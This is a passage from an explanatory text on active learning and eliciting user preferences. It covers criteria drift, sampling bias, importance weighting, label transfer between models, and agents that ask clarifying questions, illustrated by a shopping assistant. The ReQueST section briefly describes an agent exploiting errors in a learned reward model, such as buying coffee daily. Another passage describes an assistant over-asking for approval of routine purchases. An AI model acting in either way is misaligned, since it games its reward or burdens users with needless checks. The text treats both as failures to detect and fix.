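People who grade the output of language models also change their standards, and often know it. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied a tool that asks a person to grade some outputs and uses the grades to choose automatic checks for the rest. They found that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading, a problem they call *criteria drift*. Some criteria also seemed to depend on which outputs the person happened to see.

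A set of grades may mix two standards, and an automatic check fitted to all the grades may match neither standard. Asking the person grading for their criteria in advance doesn't solve this, because they don't have all of them yet.

### Agile Deliberation

In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) use borderline cases to deliberately prompt this kind of change. Their system helps a person turn a vague idea, such as "healthy food", into a written definition that a vision-language model can use to classify images. They based it on interviews with five professional content moderators and on twenty definitions that moderators had written. One concept, "beautiful images", included city parks and excluded factories. Moderators had to reconsider it when they came across an industrial site turned into a park.

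The system begins by proposing sub-concepts, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and the person decides which belong. It then looks for borderline images in four steps:

1. A language model reads the definition and writes searches for doubtful cases, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings". Each search retrieves 50 to 100 real images.
2. The system removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining images by visual features.
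3. It picks a group to show. Groups score well if they have led to useful corrections before, or if the person has rarely seen them.
4. A model writes a sentence about what makes each image in the group ambiguous. The system selects a batch with similar sentences, so that the person considers one issue at a time, such as creamy sauces.

The score in the third step for group m in round t is

μ̂(m) + β √(log t / n(m)),

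where μ̂(m) is the group's average usefulness so far, n(m) is the number of times the system has shown it, and β sets how strongly the system favours unfamiliar groups.

Wang and colleagues' method looks for images that will make the person hesitate. They chose this over uncertainty sampling because a vision-language model can be confident about images that people find ambiguous, and unsure about images that people find easy. Asking about images that make people hesitate is a poor way to collect reliable labels with little effort, but it suits a person who hasn't yet decided what the concept is, if they have the time and want to decide.

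The person labels each image and sees the classifier's verdict and reasoning. Where they disagree, the person writes a short comment, for example that a salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine. A language model expands the comments and writes several revised definitions. The system tests each revision on every label the person has given in any round, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score,

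F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the classifier's accepted images that the person also accepts, and recall is the share of the person's accepted images that the classifier also accepts. The person can then edit the winning definition by hand.

### Eighteen sessions

Nine people without professional experience of content moderation took part in the trial. Each did two sessions of about 90 minutes, one with Agile Deliberation and one in which they used an image search engine to look for borderline images and revised the definition themselves. In one session the concept was healthy food, and in the other it was "paid to play", meaning clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes of work on the definition, they labelled 200 test images.

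The table gives average F1 scores. The "short description" classifier used only the initial description of the concept. Modeling Collaborator is an earlier system in which a language model expands the description without human feedback.

| Concept | Participants' method | Short description | Modeling Collaborator | Participants' definition | Gain over short description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
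| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| Paid to play | Manual search | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | +0.08 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Healthy food | Manual search | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

Agile Deliberation beat both automatic methods on both concepts, mostly through higher precision. The comparison with manual search is much weaker evidence, because each row averages a different handful of people. For healthy food, the short description alone scored 0.82 for the people who searched manually, against 0.48 for those who used Agile Deliberation. The model evidently applied the term "healthy food" roughly as the first group did, so they had little to gain from a better definition.

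The starting points were closer for "paid to play", but the gains differed by only 0.03, with perhaps four or five people in each group. Wang and colleagues also tested the finished definitions on two smaller models from another developer. The manual definitions gained more on "paid to play" with both models (0.15 against 0.06 on one and 0.12 against 0.10 on the other), while Agile Deliberation kept its advantage on healthy food.

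The participants' reports favour Agile Deliberation more clearly. All nine preferred it, and on average they rated it as taking less effort. One explained the trouble with searching manually: "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." However, the participants rated the two methods almost equally on how easy it was to create a comprehensive definition.

A higher F1 score also doesn't show whether the definition came closer to what participants meant or participants changed what they meant to fit the definition. They labelled the test images after spending 45 minutes on a definition, and those in the Agile Deliberation sessions had also read the model's reasoning. Labels from before the session wouldn't settle the question, because they would reflect the vague idea that the session was supposed to improve.

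### Was there a boundary to find?

This leads to an objection to the idea of learning a concept by asking. When the user chose a limit for the $120 hamper, they created a boundary where there had been none, so the assistant learned nothing about their existing rule. It makes no sense to ask how accurate the assistant's rule was on hampers before that, or how many questions it needed to reach a given accuracy. An assistant that had asked about a different hamper first might have ended up with a different boundary, and the user might have been just as happy with it.

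The design of the Agile Deliberation trial somewhat supports this. Ideally, each participant would have used both methods on the same concept, but Wang and colleagues ruled that out because participants would have started the second session with a clear boundary from the first.

One reply is that the objection applies to only some cases. The user had no doubt about dish soap before the assistant asked, and the nine experts gave most of their pages the same label twice. A learner can still be right or wrong about dish soap and those pages.

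Another reply is that people draw new boundaries for reasons they already have. If the user keeps a low limit on gifts because relatives feel obliged to give something equally expensive in return, the hamper probably shouldn't count as a gift, since the aunt is only sharing a meal. The user may need a moment to see this, but they are working out what their rule implies. This reply fails when the reasons conflict. If the user also worries about spending too much on hospitality, they have to decide which concern matters more, and either decision would fit everything they thought before.

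Asking the user which of these happened is an imperfect test. Someone who discovers a view they already held will usually call an earlier answer a mistake, while someone who has made a decision may say the earlier answer was fine at the time. But people can misremember a new opinion as an old one. A better test would give two randomly chosen groups the same borderline purchases in different orders. If the order made no difference to the rules they arrived at, they were probably relying on reasons they already had. If it made a large difference, the questions helped shape the rules.

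A concept's boundary can be worth having even if someone has to create it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make the related point that before testing AI systems for contested qualities such as fairness or creativity, someone has to turn the broad idea into an explicit account that can be measured. Without this step, which they call *systematization*, it is unclear what a test should measure or what its results mean.

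A boundary that the user creates when asked should be judged by whether they keep to it later and still accept it after seeing which purchases it allows. The user should know that they are making a decision. "Your rules don't cover shared hampers. Which limit should I use?" makes this clear and leaves them free to say that they would rather decide each time, whereas "Is this hamper allowed?" suggests that the rule already contains the answer.

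### What to do with the old answers

Suppose the user allowed twelve orders for second-hand electronics in spring and refused six similar ones in autumn. The assistant is considering two rules that differ only on second-hand electronics. The user's forty other answers, twenty yeses and twenty noes, fit both rules.

The assistant could *keep* every answer at full weight, as Agile Deliberation does when it scores definitions. The rule that allows second-hand electronics then has an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the rule that forbids them, so the assistant stays with the rule the user has apparently abandoned. The user would have to refuse twenty such orders before the rule forbidding them scored higher. Keeping every answer is safest when the concept is stable and the new answers may be mistakes. A user of Agile Deliberation can also avoid the problem by editing the definition directly.

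The assistant could *down-weight* old answers, for example by halving their weight every four weeks. After 24 weeks, the twelve approvals together would count for 12/64, or about 0.19, of a fresh answer. The assistant would then adapt immediately, but a single accidental refusal would also outweigh all twelve. The method also weakens answers that haven't changed. After a year, a firm refusal to buy gift cards would count for about 1/8,000 of a fresh answer, because the assistant had no reason to ask again.

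It could *re-ask* only about second-hand electronics, since the other forty answers don't distinguish the two rules. It might pick three of the twelve approved orders at random and ask whether the user would allow them today. If the user had changed their mind about only half of the twelve, the chance of three refusals would be about 9 per cent, so three refusals would suggest a broader change, unless the user is just in a strict mood that day.

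The assistant could instead *ask the user to revise the rule*. It would point out that they used to allow second-hand electronics but have recently refused them, and ask whether it should stop buying them. This takes one question, but the question covers all second-hand electronics, so the user may agree while thinking of phones and forget about cables. The assistant can reduce that risk by listing a few past orders that the new rule would have blocked. If the user objects to blocking one of them, the assistant has a counterexample and can split the group.

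Which option is best depends on why the answer changed, as it does with the peanut butter.

| Why the answer changed | What to do with the March "yes" | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | Correct it | The same question again, later |
| Nut allergy | Keep it, as true before the allergy | Whether the allergy rules out other foods |
| Palm oil overlooked | Correct it | Earlier approvals of products with palm oil |
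| New view about sugar | Keep a record, but stop using it to predict | Whether the new rule covers everything with added sugar |

The two answers about peanut butter are the same in every row, so the assistant can't choose between the rows without more information. Often the easiest way to get it is to ask the user what changed. Their explanation may be incomplete, but "she's allergic to nuts" lets the assistant sort hundreds of products that no number of questions about price or seller would have separated. The assistant should also store the date and exact wording of each question, because the daughter may outgrow her allergy, and the user may stop worrying about sugar.

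## Why labels chosen at the boundary transfer badly

Even if the user hasn't changed their mind and every stored answer is correct, the answers can be misleading as a set. The binary search for a $300 limit produced five approvals and five refusals, and six of the ten questions were about items priced from $289 to $305. Someone who saw only those answers might think the household mostly shops for items priced around $300 and that the user refuses half of them.

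Labels chosen at the boundary suffer from *sampling bias*. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) explains that an active learner picks cases based on its own uncertainty, so its labelled cases look less and less like the cases it will have to classify. The labelled set ends up containing mostly rare cases that the learner is uncertain about, and few of the common cases that it classifies confidently.

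Sampling bias affects the whole collection of labels, so repeating the same questions reproduces it, whereas asking again may correct an error in a single label. The bias does most harm when the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true rule. Every rule in the class is then wrong on some cases, and the choice of cases determines which rule looks best, as with the $171 limit for the user who had separate limits for groceries and gifts. David MacKay argued in 1992 that a Bayesian learner could ignore the bias, but Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, reply that his argument assumes a correctly specified model.

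### A group the learner never asks about

Dasgupta and Hsu give an example with four groups of cases along a line, which hold 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent of the total. In shopping terms, the groups could be these:

| Listings | Share | Price | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 45% | $5–$20 | Allow |
| Gift cards | 5% | $60–$70 | Refuse |
| Small appliances | 5% | $100–$140 | Allow up to $120 |
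| Electronics | 45% | $220–$235 | Refuse |

The assistant considers only rules with a single price limit, and it starts by asking about ten random listings. There is a 35 per cent chance that all ten are groceries or electronics. In that case, the highest price the user has allowed is about $20 and the lowest they have refused is about $220, so the assistant puts the limit halfway between, at about $120. It next asks about the listing closest to that limit, which is a small appliance. The answer moves the limit by only a few dollars, so the next question is also about an appliance, as are all later ones.

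The assistant settles on a limit of $120 and wrongly allows every gift card, which makes it wrong about 5 per cent of listings. A limit of $40 would be wrong only about the cheaper half of the appliances, or 2.5 per cent of listings. Another thousand answers wouldn't help, because they would all be about appliances. The answers also don't reveal the error, since a $120 limit fits all of them.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* points out that a learner keeping its whole version space would not overlook the gift cards. Every limit between about $20 and $220 is still consistent with the same ten answers. Some of these limits allow gift cards and others don't, so the learner asks about gift cards. It also needs an agnostic method such as A², because no single limit fits all the answers it will get.

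Dasgupta and Hsu propose grouping the unlabelled cases into clusters before requesting any labels. Their method requests labels for random members of each cluster, splits clusters with mixed labels, and requests fewer from those where nearly all the labels agree. A few random questions about the gift cards would show that the user refuses them.

This method can waste questions on cases the user finds hard. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two clusters of equal size, one in which 5 per cent of the labels differ from the majority and one in which half do. The learner asks ten times as many questions about the second. If the user decides the purchases in the second cluster by mood, splitting that cluster further won't separate the approvals from the refusals, but a few more questions about the first cluster might have removed all its errors.

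A program that selects training data for language models can also leave out groups of examples. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, scored 10,000 examples by how much each seemed likely to improve a model's performance on school maths problems. Half were maths problems and half were general instructions. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all maths problems, and a model trained on them did 13 points worse on a maths test than one trained on 1,000 random examples. When Su and colleagues used similar scores but set quotas for source and length, the result was 12 points better than random. The scores measured expected benefit instead of doubt, but the failure was similar, because ranking examples one at a time doesn't account for what the whole selection leaves out.

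### Weighting each answer

A learner can correct for sampling bias if it chooses its questions partly at random and records the probabilities. In Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, the learner sees cases one at a time, asks about case t with probability pₜ, and gives the answer a weight of 1/pₜ. After T cases, it estimates the error rate of a rule h as

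(1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓₜ(h),

where Qₜ is 1 if the learner asked about case t and 0 if it didn't, and ℓₜ(h) is 1 if the rule gets that case wrong and 0 otherwise. A case enters the sum with probability pₜ and then counts 1/pₜ times, so on average it counts exactly once. The estimate is therefore unbiased.

Suppose the assistant looks through 1,000 listings. It asks about each of the 100 closest to its limit with probability 0.5, and about each of the other 900 with probability 0.05. Its rule is wrong about 20 of the close listings and 18 of the others, so its true error rate is 3.8 per cent. On average it gets 95 answers and its rule is wrong about 10.9 of them, an apparent error rate of 11.5 per cent. With the weights, the 10 mistakes on close listings count double and the 0.9 on other listings count twenty times, which gives the correct total of 38 mistakes.

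The correction is right only on average, and individual estimates are erratic when the probability of asking about a listing is small. If that probability is p, each listing the rule gets wrong adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the weighted count, which is 1 for the close listings and 19 for the others. The estimate's standard deviation is 19 mistakes, or 1.9 percentage points, about the same as if the assistant had asked about 95 randomly chosen listings. If the assistant asked about the other listings with probability 0.005, there would be a 91 per cent chance that it missed all 18 mistakes among them, and its estimate would then be about 2 per cent. If it asked about one of those 18, that mistake would count as 200, and the estimate would jump to about 22 per cent.

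Beygelzimer and colleagues call this variance the biggest challenge. They prove that if the probability of asking never falls below p_min, the learner needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as a passive learner. With a minimum of 0.1, that limit is 200 times as many, although in their experiments the learner needed far fewer labels than a passive one. Their preferred method sets the probability according to how much the surviving rules' predictions differ. An answer then gets a large weight only where those rules nearly agree, so the large weight can't favour one rule much over another.

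The correction doesn't work with pure uncertainty sampling, which asks about the top-ranked case with probability 1 and every other case with probability 0. Every answer the learner collects has a weight of 1, and it has no answers to weight for the cases it ignored. Farquhar and colleagues show that the corrected estimate then leaves out exactly the errors on cases that could never be chosen. The $120 limit makes errors only on gift cards, so its corrected error estimate would be zero.

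They suggest turning the learner's scores into probabilities, or asking about a random case a fixed share of the time. If one question in ten were random, a gift card would come up about once in 200 questions.

They also adapt the weights to a pool in which the learner can't pick the same case twice. The m-th of M answers from a pool of N cases gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

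where q is the probability with which the learner picked that case at that step. If every remaining case was equally likely, the weight is 1.

Correcting the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved predictions when they fitted a straight line to data that weren't quite linear. In neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias but slightly reduced accuracy. Their explanation is that a flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training error is too low an estimate of its error on new cases. Training on unusually hard cases raises that estimate and partly cancels the effect of overfitting, but the weights remove this benefit. A straight line hardly overfits, so the correction clearly helps.

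### One model learning from another's questions

In the experiments with neural networks, the model that guided the choice of cases also learned from the labels. But people often keep labelled data longer than they keep a model, because the labels cost more to replace. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested what happens when a different model learns from the same labels.

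They used three text classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates texts with a flat boundary, and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. They had each model select texts from four datasets, then trained every model on every selection. The table gives the LSTM's percentage accuracy after training on a fifth of the available texts, chosen by uncertainty sampling.

| Task | Random texts | Chosen by SVM | Chosen by CNN | Chosen by LSTM |
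|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Is a statement subjective? | 86.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| What is a question about? | 71.5 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Is a product review positive? | 68.0 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 66.3 |

Across all the text classification results, models trained on data they had selected themselves beat those trained on random data 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for models trained on data another model had selected. Most of the differences were small, but a CNN trained on product reviews chosen by a committee of LSTMs scored 65.2 per cent, compared with 74.1 per cent when trained on random reviews. The results were better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where data chosen by another model never did worse than random data.

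Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models already trained on large amounts of text. They compared performance throughout labelling, up to 1,500 texts. Transferred data did significantly better than random data in 40 of 72 combinations of dataset, selection method and pair of models, and significantly worse in 17. When they left out the first 500 labels, it did better in 56 and worse in five.

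Jelenić and colleagues attribute the failures to *acquisition sequence mismatch*, a measure of how much the texts selected at each step using one model differed from those that would have been selected using the other. Transfer tended to be worse when the mismatch was larger, although the correlations were weak, from −0.11 to −0.38. The selection method affected the mismatch more than the choice of models did. Uncertainty sampling alone failed in 11 of 24 combinations, while a method that also selected for variety in the texts failed in only two. The researchers suggest that the models had similar boundaries, but that uncertainty sampling covered them one patch at a time, in a different order for each model.

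### Results with large language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report mixed results for larger models. Most of them select from existing training examples instead of asking a person for new labels, so they are only indirect evidence about a user's answers.

*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) used a Llama model to prune training data for a Qwen model and got scores close to those from random pruning. But the pruning removed only 10 to 20 per cent of the examples, so any two selections shared most of their examples.

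The method in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026) first sets how many examples to take from each domain, such as maths or code, and then picks the highest-scoring examples within each. On Qwen and Llama models, it outperformed eight other methods, including a simple stratified sample. The researchers also found that examples from different domains were often worth more together than the sum of their separate values, while examples from the same domain were partly redundant. A good mix of domains may transfer to a new model better than a particular choice of examples, but this is only a conjecture.

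Some selections do transfer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used a small model to rank which training examples were worth rewriting, and the ranking was also useful for larger models and models from other families. It worked better than the model's own ranking for some models and worse for others. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), training on examples collected with Qwen3-8B raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulation from 83.6 to 91.0 per cent. The two models belong to the same family, and the test didn't include examples collected with Qwen3-4B itself.

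Actively chosen examples can keep an advantage after transfer only if they had one to begin with. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found a clear advantage when training a model to check the steps of a solution, using 256,000 examples chosen actively or at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage from using uncertainty to choose pairs of answers for preference training, and each round took about 20 times as long.

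*SynAct* (2026) tested which decisions by AI agents an expert should comment on. Comments on random decisions improved the agents' results by 8.2 points on average. Comments on the decisions where the agents' actions varied most improved them by only 6.8 points, and much of that variation was cosmetic. The improvement was 12.5 points when the system picked decisions that were informative about whether the task would succeed.

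### What to keep when the assistant's model changes

Suppose a developer replaces the assistant's model with one that reads whole product listings instead of just the price and two yes/no features. The user's old answers are still true, but their usefulness to the new model depends on what the assistant stored with them.

| Record | Value to the new model |
|---|---|
| The full listing and question, as the user saw them | High: it can use details the old model ignored |
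| The user's answer and reason | High: the reason may cover cases nobody asked about |
| The probability of asking each question | Useful for weighting the answers, if it was never zero |
| Answers about randomly chosen orders | High: they show how well it handles ordinary orders |
| The old model's confidence scores | Little: they describe that model's doubts |
| Labels the old model inferred | Little: they are predictions, not the user's answers |

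If the assistant stored only "$38, repeat item, familiar seller, allowed", the new model can't recover what the item was. If it had stored the listing and the user's remark that the coffee was fine because it was fair trade, the new model could apply that reason to tea and chocolate.

Gaps in the old assistant's records can also mislead the new model. The assistant didn't ask about the cigarettes because all 36 of its rules allowed them, so its records contain no refusal. The new model shouldn't treat this as approval. It will be uncertain about different purchases, including some that the records don't cover.

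A developer might also paste a user's earlier answers into a language model's prompt. If half of them are refusals, the model may predict that the user would refuse half of all requests, and start asking for approval even for routine purchases such as dish soap. The developer could reduce this risk by noting in the prompt that the questions came from near the user's limit, or by adding some ordinary approvals.

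The two-stage method of Zhang and colleagues suggests a compromise for new questions. If the old spread across groceries, gifts and electronics covered them well, the assistant could keep it and let the new model choose which items to ask about in each category.

### Measuring accuracy on random cases

The selected cases shouldn't be used to test accuracy, because they can make a rule look worse or better than it is. In the example with 1,000 listings, the unweighted answers gave an error rate of 11.5 per cent when the true rate was 3.8 per cent. For the user who refuses gift cards, they gave a rate of zero when the true rate was 5 per cent. The selected cases also don't allow a fair comparison between the old model and a new one, because they were chosen for being hard for the old model, and only the old model has trained on the answers.

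The assistant therefore needs a separate sample of randomly chosen orders, which the developer doesn't use for training. As with random checks of a proposed rule, a model that labels 60 of them without a mistake probably has an error rate below 5 per cent. The same sample can test the next model, as long as the household still shops in much the same way and nobody has tuned the model to do well on the sample.

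Lowell and colleagues point out that a random sample large enough to show whether active selection helped would use up many of the labels that active selection was meant to save. Testing on the user's own orders instead would require no extra labels, but because those are all purchases the user wanted, they can show that the assistant is too strict, not that it is too lenient.

Careful selection can sometimes reduce the number of cases needed for testing as well. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a helper model to choose test cases and applied the weights of Farquhar and colleagues to the results. In most comparisons, the estimates of performance had smaller errors than those from the same number of random cases. But with a small helper model, some estimates were worse than those from random cases.

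## Agents that propose edge cases before they act

An assistant with a new user has only a few instructions and demonstrations to go on, and even a long record of old answers may not cover the cases where a new model's predictions are uncertain. The assistant can wait for a doubtful purchase to come up, or it can use *advance elicitation*, asking the user about hypothetical cases beforehand to settle which rule they meant by their instructions or demonstrations. Unlike the answer to a permission prompt, the user's answer doesn't decide a pending purchase.

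The household's first three approvals (soap, bin bags and coffee) fit both the rule "anything up to $20" and the rule "anything the household has bought before". Asking about $10 sponges that the household often buys wouldn't distinguish the rules, because both allow them, and neither would asking about a $60 lamp, because both forbid it. But a bigger bag of the usual coffee at $40 is a near miss. It differs from an approved purchase only in size and price, and only the second rule allows it, so either answer eliminates one rule.

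A $21 bag could also separate the rules, but a user with a limit of roughly $20 might hesitate over one dollar. At $40, that user would easily say "no", while a user who cares only about repeat items would easily say "yes". Either answer would still fit other rules. For example, a user who trusts the usual shop with any order would also say "yes", so the question settles only the choice between the rules that the assistant thought to compare.

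### Distinguishing inputs

In program synthesis, software writes a program from examples of what the program should do. Suppose a user has a spreadsheet column of full names and types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". They may want the last word of each name or the second word, and for two-word names these are the same. A *distinguishing input* is one on which two programs that fit all the examples give different outputs. "Mary Ann Evans" is a distinguishing input here, because one program returns "Evans" and the other returns "Ann". The software works as follows:

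1. It finds a program that reproduces every example so far.
2. It searches for a second such program, together with an input on which the two differ.
3. It asks the user for the right output on that input and adds the answer to the examples.
4. It repeats these steps until the search for a second program fails.

At that point, all the programs that still fit behave identically on every input. The software can stop without an equivalence query if the search was exhaustive and the class contained the right program.

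Asking the user what the output should be is safer than offering the two candidates as choices. For "Gabriel García Márquez", the user would type "García Márquez", which neither program returns, so both must be wrong. A user who could only choose between "Márquez" and "García" would probably pick one, and the mistake would stay hidden.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked their language model about distinguishing inputs, strings that one automaton accepted and another rejected. Finding such inputs is harder for requests in ordinary language, because nobody can list every program that would satisfy them. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing a clarifying question as a problem in Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with picking the most informative experiment. Its agents ask questions that narrow the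 set of viable solutions.

### Comparing a robot's movements

A household robot that clears plates has to learn how fast to move and how far to stay from obstacles. People can't reliably score a single movement, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) explains, so researchers often have the robot generate two movements and ask the user which is better. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines these comparisons with demonstrations by the user.

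The robot assumes that the user values a movement ξ at

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ),

where Φ lists measurable features such as speed, and ω holds the weight that the user gives to each feature. The robot has to learn ω. It assumes that a user with weights ω prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability

e^R(ξ₁) / (e^R(ξ₁) + e^R(ξ₂)),

so the user's answers become less reliable as the two movements get closer in value.

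In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had the robot choose the pair of movements that it expected to eliminate the most possible weights, a method known as *volume removal*. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this method can produce questions that are hard to answer. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite, the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because either answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

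For two options, the volume-removal score is 1 − p₁² − p₂², where p₁ and p₂ are the robot's overall probabilities for the two answers. The score is highest when both probabilities are ½. This is true of two identical movements, so showing the user the same movement twice gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method worked in practice only because the search for the best pair could get stuck on a more useful pair.

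They replace the score with the expected information gain,

H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω).

This subtracts the user's uncertainty from the robot's, as in the comparison of the tea and the energy drink, but here the error rates come from the model of the user. The table compares three questions for which the robot assigns equal probability to both answers.

| Question | Volume-removal score | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
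|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical movements | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Users pick the one they value more 90% of the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Users always pick the one they value more | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In simulations of four tasks, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal. It also produced far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people, 15 of them with simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

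Before they started, participants ranked the features in plain language to make their answers more consistent. A user who hasn't thought about the features might find both kinds of question harder. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on its model of the user. The model rates a question as easy if the options differ clearly in value, so it would predict a quick answer even from someone torn over something it doesn't measure, such as whether the noise would wake a baby.

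### Labelling behaviour before deployment

All of these questions aim to resolve the agent's uncertainty, so they miss cases on which it is confident and wrong. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method called ReQueST that also looks for those. The system constructs hypothetical behaviour, collects the user's labels, trains a model of what the user values, and only then deploys an agent that acts on that model. It searches for four kinds of behaviour:

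- behaviour on which the model is most uncertain;
- behaviour to which the model gives the highest value, to catch an agent that would exploit errors in the model;
- behaviour to which the model gives the lowest value, to learn about unsafe situations without entering them;
- behaviour unlike anything so far, whatever its predicted value.

For the shopping assistant, a piece of behaviour could be a month of orders. Suppose it has learned that the user values cheap repeat purchases from the usual shop. The month it rates most highly might then include a bag of coffee every day. All its rules allow each $18 order, so a search for disagreement among them would never reveal the problem, but a user who saw the whole month would object immediately. The assistant would then learn to limit quantity before it had bought thirty bags.

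Searching for high values finds only the errors that make behaviour look especially good. It might still miss the cigarettes, because the assistant has no reason to rate them above soap.

In new environments with different starting conditions, agents trained with ReQueST performed at least twice as well as those trained with earlier methods. This figure doesn't measure how easily a person could label the hypothetical behaviour.

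### Edge cases and open questions from a language model

A language model can write its questions in ordinary words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the conversation so far, and told it to produce the most informative question it could. The method is called generative active task elicitation (GATE). In one version GPT-4 proposed an edge case for the user to judge, in another it asked a general yes/no question, and in a third it asked an open question. GPT-4 chose questions by its own judgment, without calculating how informative each would be, so the method has no version space and no guarantee that a question is the most informative one.

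The tasks were to predict which articles a person would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings they would accept as email addresses. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one task with one method, then labelled a fixed set of test cases. GPT-4 read what the participant had written and estimated the probability that they would say "yes" to each case. A method scored well if it quickly raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answers.

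For comparison, some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead. For articles, other groups labelled real examples, chosen either at random or for variety. The table gives the results Li and colleagues report for edge cases and open questions, including those in the later version of the paper (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | People (edge cases, open questions) | Edge cases | Open questions |
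|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 30, 31 | Better than asking nothing | Better than asking nothing and than all three comparison methods |
| Stealing bread | 30, 31 | Better than asking nothing | Better than asking nothing, and similar to written descriptions |
| Email addresses | 20, 19 | Better than asking nothing | Better than written descriptions, but not significantly better than asking nothing |

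For email addresses, the written descriptions gave slightly worse predictions than no information, so doing better than them shows little. When the researchers repeated the predictions with GPT-4o, a newer model, open questions still did better than the comparison methods for articles but did worse for email addresses. The evidence for open questions is therefore strong for articles but weak for email addresses, where only questions about edge cases clearly helped.

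This difference makes sense because a model can learn about someone's interest in hundreds of articles from one open question about hobbies, while a sample headline covers only a few. People may not think of plus signs or subdomains in email addresses until they see an example, but they can then judge it at a glance. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

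People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description. The difference was clearest for labelling examples and answering yes/no questions, so open questions probably take more effort than edge cases. People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

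After the full five minutes, GATE's advantage over the comparison methods was not always significant. So part of its benefit was speed, and beyond some point further questions added little.

### Agents that learn when to ask

Newer systems train an agent to ask good questions instead of relying on a prompt. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite precise software and research tasks as vague requests. A second language model played the user and answered the agent's questions from the precise version.

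In training, the agent received a small bonus if every question was easy to answer. It lost twice the bonus for each question the simulated user couldn't answer, and ten times the bonus for each one that would have required the user to read documentation or code. With vague instructions, agents that could ask questions scored 64.5 on finding the parts of a program to change, compared with 44.1 for agents that couldn't.

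An agent rewarded only for task success did not learn to ask well. On a version of the software task, it scored 56.8 for success, and 42.5 per cent of its sessions counted as low-effort for the user. The agent trained with all the rewards scored 56.3, but 75.6 per cent of its sessions were low-effort.

Those results all come from simulated users, who already had precise instructions to consult, were never torn about what they wanted, and never changed their minds. Li and colleagues also tried simulated people, who ranked the questioning methods much as real people did for articles and email addresses, but not for the ethics of stealing bread. Simulated users may therefore be a reasonable guide for questions about which function to fix, but a poor one for questions about values. Sun and colleagues did run a follow-up study with real users, who were more satisfied with the trained agents on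 coding tasks.

*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) trains a model to plan a series of questions and adds a second component that summarises the replies for the final response. The paper reports a 9.32 per cent improvement on standard preference-elicitation benchmarks. This gain doesn't show that a user's answers would still hold when the agent acts on them.

### From a hypothetical answer to a live one

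Suppose in May the assistant asks, "If the toaster breaks, may I replace it for up to $50?" and the user says yes. The toaster breaks in December, when the user is about to move in with a partner who owns a better one. The user answered honestly in May, but the assistant could not have included the move in its question because there was no plan to move yet.

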